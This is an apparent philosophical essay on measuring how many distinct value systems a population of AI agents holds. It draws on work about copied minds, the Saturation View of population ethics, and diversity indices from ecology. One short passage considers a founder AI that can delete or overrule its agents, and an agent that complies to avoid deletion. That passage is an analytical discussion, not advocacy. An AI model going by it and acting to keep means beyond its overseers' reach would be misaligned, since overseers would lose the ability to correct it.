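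These studies measure mistakes about facts, language, law and the quality of answers. Values have no agreed answer key, but *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared them directly. The study gave ten models, five American and five Chinese, 3,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit and recorded which of ten basic values each choice expressed. The correlation between any two models' value profiles was at least 0.99, while for pairs of people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. This somewhat overstates the models' agreement, because a profile records only how often a model chose each value, so two models could disagree about many dilemmas and still have the same profile. Some of the human variation is also noise, since each person answered only about 107 questions and gave the same answer to a repeated question just 69 percent of the time. Even so, it would be rash to assume that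 models from ten companies have ten different value systems.

### Origin, judgment and means

Agents can be independent in their origin, their judgment or their means. A pastor's daughter who becomes an atheist shares an origin with her family but judges for herself. An heir who always votes as his lawyer advises has the means to act independently but doesn't use his own judgment. A dissident in prison may have a separate origin and independent judgment, but she can't do much to act on her beliefs.

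Two agents have independent origins if no shared source explains their values. Having separate makers is only a rough sign of this. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the average error correlation was almost the same for pairs of leading models from different companies (0.42) as for pairs from the same company (0.40). Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs as causes, but didn't test them. Hossain and colleagues tested one kind of preference training on three small models, and it slightly reduced the correlation. This is evidence against such training alone making leading models err together, although the result may not hold for large models.

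How models write may be a better sign of a shared source. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models. They measured how much two models' texts had in common by compressing them together, since texts that share patterns take less space to store. After correcting for which characters the texts used, they found that models with fewer patterns in common were less likely to make the same mistakes on unrelated tests. Differences in meaning between the answers didn't predict shared mistakes. This suggests that two agents can say different things and still make the same mistakes. But the association between differences in patterns and shared mistakes was weak (−0.22 on average), and shared patterns in text are only indirect evidence of how a model produced it.

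Independent judgment means reaching a verdict without deferring to someone else. A thousand people from different villages lose much of their independence if they all ask one adviser what to do. Spiro looked for this loss among human forecasters by comparing their predictions before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Their predictions moved toward the forecasts language models would have produced, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out that people had begun to defer to the models.

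Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four notions of independence and argue that the right one depends on the network of causes through which people interact and form opinions. An inspector could draw such a network for the founder's agents by asking who wrote their values, what evidence they have all seen and whose advice they follow. If one model plays several personas, that model would be a common source of both their values and their judgment.

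An agent needs independent means to act on its values without its maker's permission. The founder gave its agents resources and votes. Suppose agent 6, the promise-keeper, votes against breaking a treaty. If the founder can cancel the vote, take back the resources or delete agent 6, the treaty lasts only as long as the founder wants it to. The founder may never have to use this power, since an agent that wants to go on keeping its promises may decide that one treaty isn't worth being deleted for. Forethought has a similar worry about people without power. They might champion rare values but could lack the AI labor to develop them, or be afraid to push too hard because they depend on the powerful.

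An agent without the means to act on its own can still point out a mistake, and a founder that wants to know its mistakes might listen. This helps if the founder overlooked something, but not if it hears the objection and rejects it. Somebody then has to be able to act on the view the founder rejected.

Giving agents secure means is also dangerous, because if nobody can overrule or delete an agent, nobody can stop it if it turns out to be destructive. One compromise is to let a court restrain agents for stated reasons, as long as the founder neither appoints nor controls the judges. People in societies with working courts live under much the same arrangement and still disagree a good deal.

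### Strangers who agree and siblings who don't

Independent agents may agree. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that people with very different worldviews widely agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. If engineers on another continent who had never heard of the founder built an AI that also turned out to maximize total welfare, it would be independent of the founder in origin, judgment and means but have the same value system. Their separate histories would not make the two plural in their values.

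Defenders can reply that agreement between independent agents has its own value. Suppose two judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 percent of the time, and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. If the judges are independent and agree, the probability that they are right is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84 percent. If one is a copy of the other, the probability stays at 70 percent. The second AI's agreement therefore gives the founder some reason to think that the founder was right about welfare. The second AI might also notice an error that the founder's copies would miss. These are good reasons to want the second AI, but it still doesn't provide a variety of values.

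Agents with a common origin can also differ deeply, as when brothers who grew up in one house end up on opposite sides of a civil war. The founder designed agent 6, so the two are not independent in origin, but agent 6 returns the boat by noon while the founder would save the ten people. It would be strange to deny that they have different value systems just because one made the other.

A defender might answer that the founder has only written down disagreements it could already imagine. Agent 6 can object to broken promises, but the founder's agents might all lack some concern that the founder never thought of. This limits how well a population selected by one maker can protect against the maker's errors, but it doesn't make agent 6 a welfare maximizer.

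Independence is therefore better understood as evidence of plurality, or as a condition for some of its benefits, than as plurality itself. We have fairly good reason to expect different values from two people who grew up in different centuries, but much less reason to expect them from two language models made by different companies. Different benefits also require different kinds of independence. An inspector who hopes that somebody has the right values should care most about independence of origin, but if she wants the founder to face opposition it can't remove, she should find out whether it can delete agent 6.

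## How much copies and near-copies add

A thousand copies of the founder guard against the founder's mistakes no better than one copy does. But each copy may also be a being with a life of its own, and a happy life seems good even if somebody else has already lived one just like it. Some philosophers think a second identical mind adds as much good as the first, some think it adds nothing, and others think each further copy adds a bit less.

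All three answers assume the minds can have experiences. Nobody knows whether a computer can, so the arguments either are about brains or assume that a computer running the right program would feel what a brain feels.

### The copied brain in pain

In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether two brains in exactly the same physical state produce two experiences or only one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification.

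Bostrom's main argument for Duplication is ethical. If someone copies a brain that is in severe pain, then under Unification the copy adds no pain, so a person who objects only to suffering has no reason to object to making it. He finds it far-fetched that torturing someone could become less wrong because a brain in exactly the same state exists somewhere else.

If the universe is infinite, as he thinks likely, and chance processes can produce any human brain state, then every such state almost certainly exists somewhere already. Under Unification, nothing anyone did could then add a pain or a pleasure to the world. Unification also implies that a brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 one evening, when it entered a state that existed nowhere else, and stop at 10:34, when it entered a state that already existed elsewhere.

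Unification would also make it harder to learn from observation. The cosmic background radiation has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers will get a reading of 3.1 through error or delusion, but they will be rare, which is why a reading of 2.7 is good evidence. If identical experiences count only once, each possible experience of either reading occurs once, so the mistaken readings are no longer rare. Bostrom allows that a defender of Unification might find another way around these problems, but he expects it to be less natural than accepting Duplication.

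### Minds that are only partly copied

If copying a mind creates a second experience, that experience has to begin at some point. To find that point, Bostrom imagines a computer with copper wires that runs a simulated mind and its surroundings. He first pictures a plane that divides every wire in half lengthwise, with no current crossing it. He then slides insulation into the plane and finally pulls the halves apart, which leaves two computers running the same program.

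The second experience must begin when the insulation goes in, because imagining a plane between the two halves changes nothing, and moving them once they are insulated doesn't seem to matter. Before the insulation goes in, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, current would flow around the block through the lower half. Once insulated, the two halves could compute different things if they received different inputs.

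The insulation could go in one component at a time. A single doubled logic gate is too simple to support any experience. But once a doubled section of circuitry is large enough to produce experience by itself, that part of the experience exists twice, while the rest exists once.

The insulation could also be leaky everywhere, so that each signal has some chance of getting through, but by luck none does while the program runs. No part of the mind is then more separate than another, so we can't say that one fragment exists twice and another once. Bostrom suggests that there might instead be a fractional number of whole experiences, perhaps 1.78. He points out that people who reject Duplication face a similar problem with fractions. A computer whose gates give the right output only 99 percent of the time might happen to run a mind without error. Any exact level of reliability at which experience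 switches on would be arbitrary, so such a machine might support 0.85 of a mind.

In *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) defend a similar conclusion. They argue that on most theories, consciousness depends on processes that can overlap or be partly integrated, so it would be surprising if conscious subjects always came in whole numbers. They also think the number may sometimes be indeterminate instead of fractional. Either way, counting beings may be hard even for an inspector who can see all the hardware. Counting their value systems needn't be as hard, since a mind that exists 1.78 times still has one set of values.

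### One novel on two shelves

In *One Self*, Zuboff argues for Unification with a thought experiment. Your brain and an exact duplicate lie at opposite ends of an operating table, and a scientist gives both the same stimulation. The scientist then swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the other. Neither you nor a quarter of you seems to have moved to the other end of the table. The same is true when the scientist swaps the second, third and fourth quarters.

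By the end, all the matter that was on the left is on the right. The result is the same as if the scientist had picked up the two brains and switched them, and then we would say that you had moved. Zuboff thinks where you are can't depend merely on how the matter got there. His solution is that there was only one experience all along, and it occurred in both brains.

Zuboff compares an experience to a novel. Two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* are one novel with one hero, and if someone cuts both copies in half and swaps the halves, the novel doesn't change. On this view, an experience is a type, and the brains that have it are its tokens. Zuboff also argues that all conscious beings are a single self, because what makes an experience "mine" is a quality that every experience has.

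Bostrom replies that the brain swap raises a puzzle about personal identity but does not count against Duplication. Two streams of experience continue throughout the operation, one for each working brain, whichever brain we call yours. The comparison with a novel is also questionable, because an experience happens at a particular time and so may be more like a performance. A theater that puts on the same play on two nights gives two performances.

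### Alice's second life

A second copy might add nothing even if Duplication is true. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines that Alice, Bob and some others are 21 and dying, and that a computer could continue their lives from brain scans. The emulations would be conscious and happy but cut off from the outside world and from each other. The programmers could run Alice's life many times instead of many people's lives once each, and this would take no more resources because they would need only one scan. Alice's lives would all be identical, down to the outcome of every coin toss.

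Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, distinguishes two intuitions against running Alice repeatedly. Replication futility holds that a second run adds no value. Someone could believe this because they accept Unification, or because they think the second run is a separate experience but the universe gains nothing from having it again. Replication inferiority is the milder view that running Alice many times adds something, but less than running different people.

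The usual explanation for diminishing returns is that we get tired of things, so an eleventh orange is worth less to us than the first. That explanation doesn't apply to copies of Alice, because no one watches the emulations and she doesn't remember her other lives. Kent still finds it hard to believe that a billion Alices would be as good as a billion different people. He also suggests that it may be unjust to give Alice many lives and Bob none. But that objection would apply equally if Alice got one enormously long and varied life, so it is weak evidence that sameness itself is the problem.

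Near-copies make simple forms of the "nothing" view look odd. Suppose a glitch slightly changes the shade of a pixel in Alice's visual field once or twice in one of her lives. Under Unification, that life is no longer identical to the others, so it counts as a new experience and could add its full value. Kent thinks tiny differences between lives should make only tiny differences to their value, so if an exact copy adds nothing, a copy with a glitch should add almost nothing. Otherwise, an AI told to maximize the number of distinct good lives could do so by running copies of Alice everywhere and changing a pixel each time.

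Kent lays out these positions without claiming to know which is right. If replication futility applies to bad lives as well as good ones, Bostrom's example of a copied brain in pain is as much a problem for it as for Unification, because both imply that adding a second brain in the same pain makes the world no worse.

### Earlier arguments for variety

Several philosophers have defended the middle position, that each additional copy adds less value than the last. Chappell (2011), in *Value Holism*, considers a "diversity principle", by which things count for less the less distinct they are. He asks readers to imagine that they are digital people about to be copied, with a hundred futures, 95 of them identical and five each unique. Anyone who would rather improve the five unique futures than the 95 identical ones is strongly committed to the principle.

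The obvious objection to Chappell's principle is that torturing a billion people is far worse than torturing one. Chappell answers that we naturally picture a billion people with different memories and thoughts, and his principle would also count their suffering separately. He thinks our intuitions are less clear about a farm of brains in vats that all have the same experiences from beginning to end. He may be right, but he also notes that if most hens in factory farms have nearly identical experiences, the principle would discount their suffering, which he finds disconcerting.

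Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, treats diversity of experience as a good alongside well-being and equality. In his main example, a society sending ships to colonize distant stars can build more of them if they all carry genetically identical founders, who will live much the same lives as their twins in other colonies. This plan produces more total well-being, and the colonists don't mind having duplicates. Livermore thinks there is still some reason to choose fewer but different colonies. He admits that valuing diversity can conflict with equal respect. If a medicine could save either a few people from a rare culture or the same number from a common one, diversity would be a reason to save the first group.

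### The monoculture problem

The most developed theory of this kind is in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill that grew out of joint work with Christian Tarsney. It starts by comparing two futures of the same size. In Variety, a vast number of people all have very good lives, and hardly any two are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety.

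Nearly every established theory of population ethics implies that Homogeneity is better than Variety, though many people think the opposite. Suppose Variety contains only three people, with welfare levels of 98, 99 and 100. Raising the first two to 100 makes two people better off and nobody worse off, which looks like an improvement. If only the number of people at each welfare level matters, the resulting three different people at 100 are as good as three identical people at 100. So three copies of the best life are better than the original three lives.

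Digital minds could make this a practical choice. A civilization could search for the mind that produces the most welfare per unit of energy and run it as often as physics allows. Standard theories tend to recommend doing this, a tendency Forethought calls the monoculture problem.

The draft argues that we would still have some preference for Variety even if it didn't help people learn and explore, and even if we were sure what is valuable and had no need to hedge. We would regret it if some wonderful kind of moment never happened because another kind was very slightly better. Most of us would also choose a long life full of different joys over one perfect moment repeated forever, even if we knew we would never get bored. And the first *David* seems to have had a value that its replicas lack.

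### How the Saturation View works

On this view, every experience has a type, which is its qualitative character. The type includes, for example, whether the experience is joyful or awestruck, visual or auditory, simple or complex, and what it represents, but not how good the experience is. A measure of distance places similar types close together, so all possible types form a kind of landscape.

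Forethought compares the landscape to a color wheel lit by tiny lamps. Each good experience sends current to the lamp at its own point on the wheel and to the lamps nearby, and better experiences send more. Each lamp gets brighter as its current rises, but more and more slowly, and never passes a fixed maximum. The value of a world is the total brightness of the wheel, minus a similar total for bad experiences:

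V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

Here I⁺(s) is the amount of positive welfare at or near type s, I⁻(s) is the amount of negative welfare, and C(s) is the most value that type s can supply. The measure μ gives the size of regions of the landscape. The function φ turns welfare into brightness. It is concave, so each extra unit of welfare adds less brightness than the one before, and it never exceeds 1.

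The draft illustrates this with a three-by-three grid of nine types and the function φ(x) = x/(x + 1). Suppose an experience with welfare 6 falls in the middle cell of one edge. Its welfare is spread equally over that cell and the five cells that touch it. Each cell gets 1 unit and so has a brightness of 1/2, for a total value of 3. An exact copy raises each of the six cells to 2 units and a brightness of 2/3, so the total becomes 4. More copies can never bring the total to 6, but a varied population can bring it close to 9.

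In this toy version, the second copy adds only a third as much as the first. MacAskill, in a follow-up also titled *The Saturation View*, says that on the full view the second copy should add almost as much. He thinks two blissful clones are a lot better than one. The function should therefore stay nearly linear until there are a great many similar experiences. For ordinary populations, the view then gives almost the same results as adding up everyone's welfare.

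Suppose every life has a welfare of 1, and n lives of one type are together worth 1,000n/(n + 1,000), a stretched version of the same curve. Very different types are too far apart to affect one another. The table compares this with adding up all lives, and with adding up only distinct ones, as Unification suggests.

| Population | Every life counts | Only distinct lives count | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
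| 1 life | 1 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 2 exact copies | 2 | 1 | 1.996 |
| 1,000 exact copies | 1,000 | 1 | 500 |
| 1,000 lives that differ only in the shade of one background object | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 500 |
| 10 very different types of life, with 100 copies of each | 1,000 | 10 | 909 |
| 1,000,000 exact copies | 1,000,000 | 1 | 999 |

The second copy adds 0.997, compared with 0.999 for the first life. The 1,001st adds 0.25, and the 10,001st less than 0.01.

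The fourth row shows how the view treats near-copies. A life that differs from another only in the slight shade of one object sits at almost the same point in the landscape, so it adds about what an exact copy would. That is a lot if there are few such lives and very little if there are many. MacAskill considered basing his view on Unification, but the best future would then contain a huge number of lives with only trivial differences, which he had set out to avoid.

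Putting a ceiling on value also helps with other problems in population ethics. On the view that adds up welfare, a minuscule chance of something sufficiently better always beats a sure thing, however good. With a ceiling of 100, a gamble between a better world and one worth nothing needs more than a 60 percent chance of success to beat a sure outcome worth 60.

### Objections and replies

Elliott Thornley objected to the draft in 2026, pointing out that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes particular people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill replies that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake must also accept that a world can be better without being better for anyone. He adds that someone who chooses a varied life makes some moments of it less good than they could be, and those moments have no complaint. The first reply seems right, though it won't persuade anyone who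 thinks that only welfare matters. The second depends on treating separate people like moments of one life, and many philosophers think people can have complaints that moments can't.

Another commenter, Vitalik, worried that if a billion people have similar, fairly good lives, it might be better to spend extra resources on making one of them a tycoon than to share them out, because the world has no tycoons yet. MacAskill concedes that this can happen. But welfare isn't part of an experience's type, so making someone richer helps only if it changes what their life is like, and inequality is never an improvement when variety stays the same.

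One commenter on *The Saturation View* said that if he had a wonderful experience and then learned that a clone had already had it, nobody could tell him that his own experience didn't count. This is compatible with the view, because the experience can be just as good for him as it was for the clone and still add less to the value of the world.

The same commenter doubted that the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, Parfit's name for the claim that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. If 10²⁰ barely good lives were all different, they might well outweigh ten million excellent lives on the Saturation View, because ten million lives are too few to come near the ceiling. But to avoid the conclusion, the view needs only one excellent population that no number of barely good lives can outweigh. To guarantee this, Forethought assumes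 that barely good experiences can cover only a limited part of the landscape. The draft offers some independent support, such as the suggestion that creative insight has no barely pleasant form, but it also appeals to the repugnance of the conclusion itself. Another reader called the assumption ad hoc, which is partly fair.

Suffering is a bigger problem for the view. If additional bad experiences also count for less and less, then in a world that already contains an astronomical amount of a certain kind of suffering, a trillion more cases would make almost no difference, and one barely happy life could outweigh them. Forethought considers such difficulties the strongest argument against the view. If suffering instead adds up without limit, a tiny chance of a vast amount of it can dominate every decision, which is the kind of result the view was meant to avoid.

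Some readers also found it implausible that many different tortures are worse than the same torture repeated, if the total suffering is equal. MacAskill has mixed intuitions about this, and suggests that one could treat all bad experiences as a single type. That would answer the objection, but it would worsen the problem that further suffering adds little badness when there is already a lot. Even a new kind of torture would count as more of the same, so it would add little unless the limit on badness were extremely high.

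A reader of MacAskill's follow-up raised a version of the infinite-universe argument. If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every type of experience has already occurred infinitely often, so each type already contributes its maximum value and no good deed can add more. The draft had already suggested two responses. One could accept this result, or use numbers that include infinitesimals, so that each good experience still adds an infinitely small amount of value. The second option gives us a reason to help people, but only as a tie-breaker between worlds that otherwise have the same value.

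### Many lives, one outlook

Bostrom counts experiences, Kent compares lives, and Forethought's landscape can apply to either, but none of these theories compares value systems. A population can vary greatly in its experiences or lives and very little in its values, or the reverse.

Suppose one of the founder's copies designs bridges, another studies octopuses and a third spends decades talking with lonely people. After a century they have had very different experiences, so the Saturation View would count them as a varied population. But they all still choose the act with the largest sum of welfare, so they share one value system. Conversely, soldiers in opposite trenches may live through the same wet winter, eat the same food and miss their families in the same way while fighting for incompatible causes.

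A single outlook shared by everyone in a world could even produce the greatest possible variety of lives. If the founder became convinced of the Saturation View, it would fill the galaxies with as many kinds of happy being as it could, and might give them all the same belief in variety so that they carried on the work. MacAskill similarly suggests that future beings who value variety might agree to live in very different ways instead of all pursuing the same best life.

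Variety in values and variety in experience overlap. Chappell gives differences in lifestyle and fundamental goals more weight under his principle than differences in hair color, and Livermore counts lost religions and worldviews as lost ways of experiencing the world. Obeying a command may feel different from pitying a child, so agent 5 and the founder may have different experiences when they perform the same act. Still, a measure of experience would register a difference in values only if it affected how life felt. Agent 6 and the founder have different values, but they might have much the same experiences for years if nobody lent them a boat.

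A copy can matter fully as a being without adding to moral plurality. If agent 1 can suffer, Duplication implies that its pain counts as much as the founder's. Unification would rarely imply otherwise, because agent 1 starts to see and do different things as soon as the copying is over, so its experiences soon differ from the founder's. Deleting agent 1 might be a serious wrong, but it would not reduce the number of value systems in the world.

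How similar people's values are is a separate question from how much each person matters. Finding that a thousand people share one value system doesn't tell us how much any of them matters. Keeping the questions separate also makes it safer to ask the first one. Kent warns that measures of how similar human lives are could become thinly disguised attempts to dehumanize groups that somebody dislikes.

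A measure of moral plurality could use the idea of a landscape, with value systems in place of experiences, but the gentle curve doesn't suit it. A second happy life may be worth almost as much as the first, but a second agent with the founder's values adds far less than a whole new value system. On the curve in the table, a thousand agents who all shared the founder's outlook would score 500, more than half the score of a thousand agents split evenly among ten very different outlooks. Kent's point about glitches also applies here. If an exact copy of the founder adds no new value system, then agent 3, which differs only in giving 5 percent more weight to the worse off, should add very little.

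## Where to divide a continuous family of value systems

Agent 3 gives 5 percent extra weight to the worse off. The founder could just as easily have chosen 4 percent or 6, or made an agent for every figure in between. Agents that share a design but differ in their numerical settings form a parameterized family. The value systems in such a family are hard to count because there are no gaps between one and the next.

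### A family with one setting

Suppose each agent raises every person's welfare to a power a, between 0 and 1, and picks the act that maximizes the sum of the results. With a = 1, the agent is the founder. With a = 0.5, the agent adds up square roots, so a rise in one person's welfare from 1 to 4 counts as much as a rise from 81 to 100. The lower a is, the more strongly the agent favors the worse off.

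Take two people with welfare of 100 and 1. The founder's sum is 101, so it would be equally satisfied if both people had 50.5. The agent with a = 0.5 gets 10 + 1 = 11, and two people at 30.25 would give the same sum, because the square root of 30.25 is 5.5. In general, the equal level that an agent finds just as good is

x = ((100^a + 1) / 2)^(1/a)

| Setting a | Equal level judged as good as (100, 1) | Weight of a small gain for the person at 1, compared with the person at 100 |
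|---|---|---|
| 1 (the founder) | 50.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | about 50.2 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 30.25 | 10 |
| close to 0 | about 10 | about 100 |

The agent with a = 0.99 gives the person at 1 about 5 percent extra weight, so in this example it is nearly the same as agent 3.

If each agent must choose between (100, 1) and an equal level for both people, the founder and the agent at 0.99 disagree only when the equal level is between about 50.2 and 50.5. They never disagree if the inspector offers only whole numbers. The agent at 0.5 disagrees with both of them about every whole number from 31 to 50.

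If the inspector can offer any number, every setting of a is a separate value system under the verdict test. Any two settings have different equal levels, so two agents with those settings will disagree about an offer between those levels. There are therefore infinitely many value systems between a = 0.99 and a = 1, though few people would call a population drawn from that range pluralistic.

### Ninety-eight versions of one theory

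MacAskill's counterexample to fine-grained counting uses a family like this one. Suppose Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit that is shared unequally and a slightly smaller one that everyone shares equally. She gives utilitarianism a 2 percent chance of being true and 1 percent to each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which differ in how much extra weight they give the worse off. Under all 98 versions she should choose the equal benefit, but they disagree in a few rare cases and so count separately. Utilitarianism is then the most probable single theory, so under My Favourite Theory she should follow it and do something she is 98 percent sure is wrong.

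Gustafsson suggests that this result may seem mistaken because we think Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right. But that policy can lead to cycles. Suppose she is equally confident in three theories, which rank three options from best to worst as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three theories rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. If she starts with B, she will pay a little to swap it for A, then a little more to swap A for C, and more again to swap C for B, leaving her with the option she started with and less money. A weaker policy, which only forbids acting on theories she finds very improbable, makes such cycles rarer but doesn't prevent them.

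If the result instead seems mistaken because the 98 versions belong together, Gustafsson's answer is to group them. He also considers the objection that counting each version separately is biased against theories with an adjustable number, since nobody can be very confident of one exact value. He replies that the bias may be deserved, because depending on an arbitrary number is a defect in a theory.

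That last reply has some force when a person is deciding what to believe, but none when an inspector is counting agents, because an agent with a = 0.93 exists however arbitrary its setting is. The argument about grouping is also weaker than it looks, because the obvious group, "every setting below 1", puts the agent at 0.99 with the agent at 0.5, though they disagree about twenty whole-number offers. It also separates the agent at 0.99 from the founder, with which it agrees about every such offer. Gustafsson mentions a variant by Christian Tarsney that merges theories as far as their contents can be compared, then follows the most plausible group. To apply it here, someone would have to decide whether a unit of welfare can be compared with a unit of its square root.

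### Why a cut-off fails

The inspector might treat two agents as having the same value system whenever their settings differ by no more than a fixed amount. Suppose she sets the limit at 0.3 and meets five agents, with settings of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. (At 0, logarithms replace the powers, which would all equal 1.)

The same agents and the same cut-off of 0.3 can give different numbers of value systems, depending on how we count. Each agent is within 0.3 of its neighbors, so merging every agent with its neighbors puts the whole line into one value system. If we instead start a list with the agent at 0 and add only agents that differ by more than 0.3 from everyone already on it, we get three value systems, at 0, 0.5 and 1. If we start from 0.25 and add 0.75, we can add no one else, so we get two.

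The counts vary because similarity, unlike exact sameness, need not carry over along a chain (it is not transitive). A stricter cut-off doesn't help, because even with a limit of 0.01, a hundred small steps connect the founder to an agent that would accept an equal level of about 10 in place of (100, 1). Dividing the line into fixed boxes avoids the chain, but a border at 0.5 gives agents at 0.499 and 0.501 different value systems, while agents at 0.501 and 1 share one.

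In *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) describe the same difficulty in social media feeds. A propaganda campaign can use AI to write thousands of variants of one claim, from close paraphrases to loosely related arguments, and no threshold reliably separates the duplicates from independent posts. They conclude that redundancy is a matter of degree. It seems right to treat redundancy among value systems the same way instead of looking for a border.

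### Effective numbers

Ecologists have a similar problem with species. Six species of barnacle are less diverse than six very different species, but the most common measures of biodiversity give both communities the same score. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, solve this by giving each pair of species a similarity score from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Their measure is an effective number, meaning how many equally common, wholly dissimilar species would be as diverse as the community being measured.

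For value systems, let pᵢ be the share of the population that holds value system i, and let Zᵢⱼ be the similarity between systems i and j. Then

(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼpⱼ

is the average similarity between a holder of system i and a randomly chosen member of the population. It is high for ordinary members and low for unusual ones. Averaging it over everyone gives the expected similarity of a random pair, and the effective number is 1 divided by that average:

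D = 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ(Zp)ᵢ

Suppose the founder makes a hundred agents, and any two of them have a similarity of 0.95. Two random draws with replacement pick the same agent 1 time in 100, and an agent's similarity to itself is 1. The average similarity is therefore 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9505, and the effective number is its reciprocal, about 1.05. A million such agents would still score less than 1.053. Three agents with a pairwise similarity of 0.1 have an average of 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1 = 0.4, which gives an effective number of 2.5. By this measure, the three agents are more than twice as plural as the hundred.

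Splitting a type into similar versions now changes the effective number only slightly. Leinster and Cobbold imagine three unrelated species with shares of 10, 30 and 60 percent, which have an effective number of 2.17. Biologists then decide that the most common species is really two, each with a 30 percent share. The effective number rises to 3.57 if the two are treated as unrelated, but only to 2.26 if they are given a similarity of 0.9.

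Tracy could apply the same idea by following the theory with the highest (Zp)ᵢ, which counts her confidence in a theory together with her confidence in similar ones. If the 98 versions are 0.95 similar to each other and 0.5 similar to utilitarianism, each version scores about 0.94 and utilitarianism 0.51, so she chooses the equal benefit without deciding where prioritarianism ends. But with two unrelated theories, this rule is the same as My Favourite Theory, so Gustafsson's later argument against that policy still applies.

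The formula above is one of a family. Leinster and Cobbold let the user choose an order q, which controls how little rare types count:

D = (Σᵢ pᵢ(Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

The earlier formula is the case of order q = 2. For 999 copies of the founder and one promise-keeper who shares nothing with them, the effective number is 2 at order 0, where rare types count as much as common ones, but 1.002 at order 2. Order 0 makes sense for someone who hopes that at least one agent has the right values and can act on them alone. If the agents settle everything by majority vote, a lone promise-keeper changes almost nothing, so a higher order describes the population better. Leinster and Cobbold recommend plotting the effective number for all orders, because which of two communities is more diverse can depend on the order.

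Leinster and Meckes (2015) point out in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* that when similarity is taken into account, equal shares do not always give the most diverse population. Suppose the founder and agent 3, both welfare maximizers, are 0.9 similar, and neither has anything in common with agent 6, a promise-keeper. If each type makes up a third of the population, the effective number at order 2 is 1.88. It reaches its maximum of 2.05 when about 49 percent of the population are promise-keepers and the two kinds of welfare maximizer divide the rest equally. Leinster and Meckes prove that the same distribution maximizes diversity at every order.

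### The scale decides the count

All of these results depend on the similarity scores, and for a continuous family somebody has to decide how quickly similarity should fall as settings move apart. A common formula, which Leinster and Cobbold also use, makes similarity equal to exp(−k × distance), where k is a constant. If a very large population has settings spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average similarity of a random pair is

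2(k − 1 + e^(−k)) / k²

and the effective number at order 2 is 1 divided by this.

| k | Similarity of a = 1 and a = 0.99 | Similarity of a = 1 and a = 0.5 | Effective number of the whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 0.37 | less than 0.01 | 50.5 |

The agents are the same in every row, but an inspector who uses k = 1 will count little more than one value system, while one who uses k = 100 will count about fifty. Adding agents between the existing ones wouldn't remove this difference, since these figures already assume an unlimited number of agents.

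Whatever k is, a population spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 has a higher effective number than one confined to settings between 0.9 and 1. At k = 10, the effective numbers are 5.6 and 1.4. So an inspector who can't say how many value systems a population holds may still be able to say which of two populations holds more.

Even the ranking can depend on the similarity scores when the populations differ in more complicated ways. Leinster and Cobbold give counts of butterflies from six species in the canopy and the understorey of a rainforest in Ecuador. If all species count as unrelated, the canopy is more diverse at order 2, with an effective number of 3.7 species against 3.2 in the understorey. But most of the canopy butterflies belong to a single genus. If two species in the same genus have a similarity of 0.5, the canopy falls to 2.4 and the understorey to 2.8, so the understorey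 becomes the more diverse. Leinster and Cobbold admit that 0.5 is arbitrary, but argue that ignoring the genera would be worse because it would amount to setting that similarity to 0.

They also accept that there is no single correct way to assign similarity scores, and reply that diversity depends on which characteristics a person considers important. For instance, strains of the malaria parasite look almost identical when researchers compare their whole genomes. But a researcher who cares about how the immune system recognizes the strains should compare only the genes responsible for that recognition, and will find much more variety.

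This is a reasonable answer, but it means the formula can't settle disputes between the rival tests, because those disputes carry over into the similarity scores. Suppose an inspector scores the six agents by their verdicts. She gives agents 1, 2, 4 and 5 a similarity of 1 to each other, agent 3 a similarity of 0.99 to those four, and agent 6 a similarity of 0.2 to everyone else. The effective number is 1.29. If she thinks reasons matter as well and lowers agent 5's similarity to agents 1 to 4 to 0.5, the number rises to 1.50.

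### Weights that near-copies can't inflate

An effective number describes a whole population and doesn't determine how much influence each agent should have. If every agent gets one vote, anyone who can make enough near-copies can win any election. Merging the near-copies before the vote would require a similarity cut-off, which brings back the problem of where to draw the line.

Clone-robust weighting is an alternative. A weighting divides a total of 1 among the members of a group, and it is clone-robust if adding near-copies of one member barely changes the weights of the rest. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, developed the idea for combining tests of AI models, where ten similar tests would otherwise count ten times. Berriaud and colleagues extended it to any measure of distance. Their rules for a weighting are:

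- Positivity: every member gets some weight.
- Symmetry: members whose positions are interchangeable, going by the distances, get equal weights.
- Clone fairness: members that are close together get similar weights.
- Continuity: moving members slightly changes the weights only slightly.
- Locality: adding near-copies of a member hardly affects members beyond a chosen distance from it.

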